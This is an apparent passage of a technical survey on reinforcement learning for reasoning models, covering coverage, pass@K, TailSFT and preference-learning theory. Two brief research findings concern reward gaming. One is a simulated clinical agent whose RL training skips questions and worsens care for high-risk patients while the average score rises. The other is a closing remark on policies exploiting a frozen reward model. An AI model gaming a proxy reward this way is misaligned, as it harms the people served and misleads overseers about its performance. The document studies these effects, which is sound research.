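A narrower version of the objection is that the model had been trained on the output of earlier reasoning models and only reproduced their habits. To test this, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. On AIME 2025, held after the base model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Copying from o1 therefore probably doesn't explain the gain. The broader objection remains, because Qwen2-Math is a specialised maths model and was surely trained on many worked solutions.

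DeepSeek's other tests show that the results depend heavily on the base model. Its early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed to improve on AIME, and the models' answers became repetitive as the answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially. DeepSeek concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model works only if the model is large enough. But Qwen2-Math improved with only 7 billion parameters, so the content of the pretraining data probably matters as well.

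For smaller models, imitating a strong teacher worked better than reinforcement learning alone. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size reached 72.6% after supervised training on the 800,000 examples from R1's second supervised stage. DeepSeek's largest model had to find good reasoning by trial and error, but smaller models could then learn from its answers.

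### Starting before pretraining has finished

R1 encouraged other groups to try reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential". But supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning was still the standard sequence when *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that order was necessary.

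They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from high-quality maths data, and saved copies along the way. From each copy they ran reinforcement learning alone, supervised fine-tuning alone, and one followed by the other. Supervised fine-tuning used one worked solution per maths problem. Reinforcement learning used GRPO and a rule that checked the final answer, with no worked solutions at this stage. All the runs continued until their results levelled off.

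On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 2% to about 18% after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. A common rule of thumb for a model of this size is about 20 billion tokens. From 10 billion tokens onwards, reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training alone and matched supervised training followed by reinforcement learning in accuracy on a single attempt.

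However, the earliest results make the method look more reliable than it is, because Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked. Some runs started between 4 billion and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed.

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations was also less effective than supervised training on MATH-style competition problems. Increasing the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't increase the gain from it. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in maths and reasoning to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and reinforcement learning then matched supervised training with one solution per problem. Sampling more answers to each question made no difference to the final result.

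This supports the idea that pretraining had already supplied the demonstrations. The extra text gave the model more relevant knowledge before reinforcement learning began, which helped more than making the model four times as large. Extra text may also explain why Qwen2-Math succeeded where DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model failed, though the experiments differ too much to be sure.

The number of demonstrations mattered too. The dataset had an average of 23 correct solutions per problem, and on GSM8K, training on all of them before reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy on a single attempt. The argument for skipping the supervised stage is therefore strongest when good solutions are scarce. Whether solutions were scarce or plentiful, supervised training lowered scores on six tests outside maths by an average of 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

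Bansal and colleagues also combined the two methods, averaging a supervised update and a reinforcement update at every step. The Atari agent of 2018 similarly kept learning from its demonstrations throughout reinforcement learning. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, the combination was the most likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, and it preserved the model's general abilities. But on a single attempt it was less accurate than either method alone.

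## How supervised training widens or narrows what reinforcement learning can find

Supervised training can move a model's single-attempt accuracy and its success over many attempts in opposite directions. The combined training that Bansal and colleagues tested, for example, improved success over 32 attempts but lowered accuracy on a single attempt. Single-attempt accuracy measures how good a model already is, while success over many attempts is a better guide to how much reinforcement learning can improve it.

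In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) changed supervised fine-tuning to protect success over many attempts, then ran reinforcement learning to see whether this helped. All their rewards came from checkable maths and coding tasks.

### One success in K attempts

Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K samples succeeds. If the model solves problem $x$ with probability $p(x)$ on each attempt, then

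$$\text{pass@}K = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[1 - (1 - p(x))^K\bigr]$$

With a success rate of 10% per sample, the chance of at least one success in 16 samples is 81%. The chance falls to 15% at a success rate of 1%, and to 0.16% at a rate of 0.01%.

These differences matter because GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage over the rest of its group. If all 16 answers in a group fail, every advantage is 0, so the question contributes no gradient. At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one group in 625 contains a correct answer for the policy to learn from.

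### Better on average, worse over many attempts

Malladi and colleagues demonstrate the conflict with a small model that finds paths through graphs. Each graph has eight valid paths. Pretraining teaches the model to pick any of them, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches it to pick the one that earns a reward. One of two opposite rules determines that path, depending on a property of the graph that is hard to compute.

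Suppose one rule applies to three quarters of the graphs, another applies to the rest, and the model can't tell which graphs are which. If it always follows the common rule, it succeeds on 75% of graphs, however many attempts it gets. If it follows the common rule on 75% of attempts and the other rule on the rest, it succeeds on only 62.5% of graphs with one attempt but 97% with eight. Reinforcement learning then has a correct attempt to reinforce on nearly every graph, rather than on only three quarters of them.

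In the experiment, ordinary fine-tuning made the model rely too heavily on the common rule. It gave the best single-attempt accuracy and the lowest loss, but three versions of fine-tuning that stopped training on examples the model had already learned did much better when the model had eight attempts.

The same conflict appears in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's open model. Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on one maths dataset and three coding datasets. In the 17 combinations of dataset and benchmark they report, ordinary fine-tuning raised pass@1 in 15 but lowered pass@16 in 11, though five of those drops were under two points and could be noise. The largest drops were on CruxEval-I, where the model must find an input that makes a program produce a given output. After training on the BigCode dataset, pass@1 on that benchmark rose from 25.7% to 29.8%,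 while pass@16 fell from 70.5% to 61.7%.

Other demonstrations widened what the model could find. Training on the OpenCodeInstruct dataset raised pass@16 on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, from 79.3% to 86.0%. So whether supervised training narrows or widens what a model can find depends heavily on the demonstrations.

### The coverage profile

Pass@K requires a way to check answers. A measure introduced by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead compares the model with whatever produced its training examples. If $\pi_D$ is the distribution of answers from that source and $\pi$ is the model, the coverage profile at scale $N$ is

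$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi_D \,\|\, \pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi_D}\!\left[ \frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N \right]$$

It is the share of the source's answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the source does. Despite the name, a lower number means better coverage.

Suppose the source writes four different solutions to a problem, each a quarter of the time, and the model gives them probabilities of 40%, 5%, 1% and 0.01%. The ratios of the source's probability to the model's are about 0.6, 5, 25 and 2,500. At $N = 16$, the model misses the two solutions with ratios above 16, so the profile is 50%. At $N = 100$, it misses only the last one, and the profile is 25%.

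The scale corresponds roughly to a sampling budget. If the profile at $N = 16$ is 10%, then 96 samples are enough to bring the chance of finding a correct answer to within 15 percentage points of the source's own success rate. Chen and colleagues also prove a worst-case result in the other direction, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling. They don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary" for methods like GRPO.

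The training loss is not enough to show how much of the source's output a model has missed, because the loss is an average that a few bad misses can dominate. Suppose a solution appears in one of every 1,000 demonstrations. A dataset of 500 demonstrations has a 61% chance of not containing it, and a model that exactly matches such a dataset gives the solution a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the source to the model is then infinite, even though the model has missed only 0.1% of what the source would write.

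Chen and colleagues' main theorem shows that training to predict the next token tends to produce good coverage anyway. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the model makes a tenth of 1,000 demonstrations at least 100 times less likely than the source does.
2. Each of those 100 demonstrations costs the model at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, of log-likelihood relative to the source. The total cost is at least 460 nats.
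3. The model can win some of this back by fitting accidents of the sample. How much it can win back depends on how flexible the family of models is, and not directly on how long the answers are.
4. With enough demonstrations, the cost exceeds anything the model can win back. The source's own distribution would then fit the data better, so training that finds the best fit can't have ended at this model.

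The theorem assumes that some model in the family matches the source exactly and that training finds the best fit, but real training takes many small steps. For a simplified linear model trained in one pass, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient descent can produce a model whose coverage worsens as answers get longer, and that rescaling the gradients fixes this.

The theorem applies only to solutions that the source of the demonstrations would write, so it need not contradict the OLMo results. If the base model also knew a method that the demonstrators never use, maximising likelihood makes that method less probable. Coverage of the source can also decline during training, as it sometimes did in Chen and colleagues' own graph experiments even while the KL divergence steadily improved.

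### What TailSFT leaves out

Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every demonstration, including those the model can already produce easily. That probability has to come from other answers. TailSFT instead stops training, for the moment, on the demonstrations that have improved most:

1. Before training, it records the base model's loss on every demonstration.
2. At each step, it measures how far the loss on each demonstration in the batch has fallen.
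3. It drops a fixed or gradually rising fraction of the batch, starting with the demonstrations whose loss has fallen furthest.
4. It updates the model on the rest.

In two of the coding setups, for example, it dropped two of every eight demonstrations. For maths, the fraction it dropped rose from zero to a half over the run.

The comparison with the base model preserves the relative probabilities that model gave to different answers. Suppose two correct answers start at 1% and 0.1%. If training on each answer stops once it is five times as likely as it was, they end at 5% and 0.5%, still a ratio of ten to one. A fixed threshold of 3% would push both towards 3%.

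Malladi and colleagues prove that, with the best setting, the relative rule covers the ideal policy at least as well as ordinary fine-tuning or any fixed threshold. The proof leaves out prompts. It also defines the ideal policy as the base model with all its wrong answers removed, which assumes that the base model already gives correct answers the right relative probabilities. On the graph task, where every example had the same room to improve, TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters.

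On OLMo 3, TailSFT had higher pass@16 than ordinary fine-tuning in 15 of 18 comparisons, and in 10 of them the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. The effect on pass@1 was mixed. The largest gain in pass@16 was on CruxEval-O, which asks for a program's output. After training on BigCode, pass@16 was 24.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 41.0% with TailSFT, compared with 32.1% for the base model. On AIME problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the base model's score from 20.9% to 15.2%, while TailSFT lowered it only to 18.3%.

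Malladi and colleagues then trained pairs of these models with GRPO, using four answers per question and keeping the settings the same within each pair. The table shows percentages before and after reinforcement learning. In the table, MATH refers to the hardest level of the MATH-500 benchmark, and MBPP+ is a set of short programming tasks.

| Test and SFT data | SFT method | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
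|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Ordinary | 24.8 | 57.7 | 66.4 | 83.8 |
| | TailSFT | 25.2 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 87.1 |
| AIME, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Ordinary | 3.7 | 14.4 | 15.2 | 32.8 |
| | TailSFT | 4.0 | 15.6 | 18.3 | 36.1 |
| MBPP+, BigCode | Ordinary | 53.0 | 69.6 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| | TailSFT | 51.4 | 73.5 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| MBPP+, Magicoder | Ordinary | 55.4 | 70.5 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
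| | TailSFT | 54.6 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| MBPP+, OpenCodeInstruct | Ordinary | 58.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 84.2 |
| | TailSFT | 55.8 | 76.3 | 82.4 | 84.0 |

In all three coding comparisons, the TailSFT model had lower single-attempt accuracy before reinforcement learning and higher accuracy afterward. Choosing the starting policy by its initial accuracy would have led to the less accurate final model each time.

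The case for filtering is weaker than the table suggests. For BigCode and Magicoder, the ordinary models used a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and the TailSFT models used $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so filtering wasn't the only difference. The appendix reports ordinary fine-tuning at $1 \times 10^{-5}$, which reached 79.5% pass@16 on MBPP+ with BigCode and 80.7% with Magicoder. Both figures are higher than TailSFT's in the table, though with some loss of single-attempt accuracy. A lower learning rate seems to preserve coverage too, and the main reinforcement learning comparison doesn't include those runs.

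In the three comparisons with matching learning rates, TailSFT improved final accuracy by 1.2 to 2.6 points. The gain is modest, but the method adds almost no overhead. Other recent methods with the same aim cap the model's confidence, reward entropy during fine-tuning or clip the updates to individual tokens.

Malladi and colleagues also offer a test for when filtering is worth trying. The test compares how much coverage ordinary fine-tuning lost and gained on problems that the base model solves sometimes but not always. In all 11 cases where it lost more than it gained, TailSFT improved coverage or left it essentially unchanged.

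### Many samples, few labels

In preference learning, a human judgement usually costs far more than another sample from the model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore count the two separately. Their measure of coverage is the largest ratio between the best policy under a KL penalty, $\pi^*$, and the starting policy $\rho$:

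$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

$C$ is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the starting policy to get a very good one. The KL penalty limits $C$. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the formula for the best policy implies that $C$ is below $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a weaker penalty, the best policy can be much further from the starting policy.

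A method that collects feedback only on samples from its current policy can need a number of labels that grows with $C$. Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the policy as it trains, has this growth in the worst case. Methods designed to find informative answers can avoid it, and the number of labels they need depends on the number of features that determine the reward.

But they still have to draw enough samples. Foster and colleagues prove this with a problem in which a single hidden answer earns the high reward. Unless an algorithm collects labels for a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, it must either draw about $C$ samples from the starting policy or search through possible policies until one favours the hidden answer, which takes time exponential in the number of features.

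Their own algorithm nearly achieves the best of both. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting policy and requests feedback only when a pair differs enough from those already judged. It then fits a reward to the feedback and uses it to pick better answers from the starting policy's samples, ignoring the fitted reward where a comparison differs too much from those already judged. The algorithm makes up for poor coverage by drawing more samples, without using more labels.

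These results assume that training changes only a final layer of weights on top of fixed features, that the best policy can be represented this way, and that feedback is correct on average. Still, they carry over to preferences better than most theory about checkable rewards, because the algorithm already collects feedback on two answers at a time and is easy to extend to comparisons.

Foster and colleagues also show that exploring step by step can require much less computation, under a further assumption about the form of the best policy. Suppose a good answer takes ten steps, and the starting policy gets each one right a tenth of the time. On average, it gets the whole answer right once in 10 billion attempts. If the learner can return to a promising partial answer and continue from there, each step takes about ten attempts. Salimans and Chen gained the same advantage in Montezuma's Revenge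 by restarting the game from points along a recorded demonstration.

### Why fixed pairs need broader coverage

A fixed dataset of comparisons can include good answers and still leave the reward for other answers undetermined. Suppose people have compared answers A and B many times but have never seen answer C. A reward function that rates C far above A and one that rates it far below B can fit the comparisons equally well. More comparisons of A and B can't show which is right.

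This problem is especially direct in DPO. Dividing the probabilities of both answers in a pair by ten does not change its loss, and the freed probability can go to answers nobody has judged.

An online method can correct such a mistake once the policy starts to write C. The starting policy therefore has to reach good answers, or at least steps towards them, but it doesn't have to produce every bad answer in advance. With fixed pairs, the data must also cover the bad answers that training might otherwise favour. A KL penalty reduces the number of such answers, which is one reason it matters more when the comparisons are fixed.

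An SFT model that writes the fixed pairs therefore needs to produce varied answers, including good ones for training to reinforce and enough different bad ones for the comparisons to rule out.

### Removing the emergencies from the demonstrations

Good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will use it. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, tested this with simulated patients. They used a 4-billion-parameter medical version of Google's Gemma. The model asks about symptoms one at a time and then chooses an action, such as routine care or emergency treatment. A fixed formula scores the action and subtracts 0.03 for each question. Because the simulator is fully known, Murphy and Saenz can calculate the best strategy.

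They fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of that strategy after removing some or all of the high-risk patients. When all were removed, the model never chose emergency treatment in the sampled conversations, so reinforcement learning had no such choice to reinforce. They tried to repair only a milder version, which was trained with 30% of the high-risk examples and chose emergency treatment in 21% of samples.

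That version looked like a promising starting point because, for each of 14 high-risk test patients, at least one of its 12 attempts was about as good as the best possible strategy. But its typical attempt was poor, with an average score of −0.285.

Murphy and Saenz tried two kinds of reinforcement learning. One gave extra reward for questions that reduced uncertainty about the patient's condition. It raised the average high-risk score to 0.092, but the number of high-risk patients with at least one near-optimal attempt fell from 14 to 2. The other trained question-asking and decision-making separately. It raised the average to 0.040, but the number of high-risk patients with a near-optimal attempt fell to 5, and the model began asking low-risk patients too many questions. Both methods made the model's worst mistakes and its best behaviour less common.

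This is evidence that coverage isn't sufficient, but it comes from only one training run per method, on a small model and a handful of patients. Both runs also finished with lower overall scores than they started with, so the training setup may explain the result as much as the rarity of the emergencies does.

Another of their experiments shows supervised training widening what the model can do. In a task about refilling prescriptions, demonstrations raised the number of high-risk patients with a near-optimal attempt from none of seven to all seven. Reinforcement learning on the outcome alone then increased the overall score from 0.318 to 0.431, mostly by cutting the average number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but the high-risk score fell from 0.195 to 0.032. High-risk patients were rare, so skipping questions still raised the average score. The Atari agents also got worse when their imitation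 loss faded in the hardest games, but their decline showed in the score, whereas here the rising average hid the decline for high-risk patients.

### New solutions or likelier ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning finds solutions that the starting model didn't have or only makes existing ones more likely. Malladi and colleagues cite papers including *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that training on checkable rewards can raise pass@1 without raising pass@K for large K. But they also cite *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) for evidence that longer training on more varied tasks can extend what a model can solve.

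Their own results give some support to each side. On MBPP+, reinforcement learning starting from the ordinary BigCode model raised pass@1 by 16.5 points but pass@16 by only 1.2. The policy seems to have learned to give reliably the answers it could already give occasionally. On the hardest MATH problems, however, pass@16 rose by 17 points, so after training the model solved many problems it had previously failed in 16 attempts.

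However, failing 16 times is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem. If training raises the success rate from 1% to 10%, pass@16 rises from 15% to 81%, even though the starting model could already solve the problem occasionally. To rule out such occasional successes, researchers would have to sample the starting model many thousands of times.

But very large samples make the starting model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The checker accepts a lucky guess as a solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the reasoning, and Malladi and colleagues cite it as evidence that these rewards can promote correct reasoning already latent in the base model.

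Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a solution combines five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It finds the solution once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds on 59% of attempts. The starting model already gave that solution some probability, so in one sense training only made it more likely. In practice, sampling 16 answers from the starting model, or even 1,000, would almost certainly have missed it.

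Current evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning runs on narrow tasks mostly make a model more reliable at producing solutions it can already find. Finding new solutions seems to depend on easier successes that lead towards harder ones. A starting policy that covers a broad range of solutions helps in both cases.

### From checked answers to preferences

TailSFT and the clinical experiments used rewards that a program can calculate, so their results don't directly show what happens when the reward comes from people's comparisons.

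Groups in which every answer fails are much less of a problem with a learned reward model, because it gives even poor answers slightly different scores, but those differences may not be informative. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within the group, so if half the answers score 0.50 and half 0.52, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if half had failed and half had succeeded. If the starting policy writes only mediocre answers, a reward model may therefore train it on noise, whereas a checker that fails them all would give it no signal.

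In preference learning, coverage also affects which answers people compare. A method such as TailSFT might therefore improve comparisons as well as exploration, although Malladi and colleagues didn't test this.

Broader coverage could also do harm, because a policy that can produce more unusual answers can also produce more that the reward model scores too highly. Preserving the starting policy's variety is therefore less risky when people will keep judging the policy's answers than when the policy will train against a frozen reward model.
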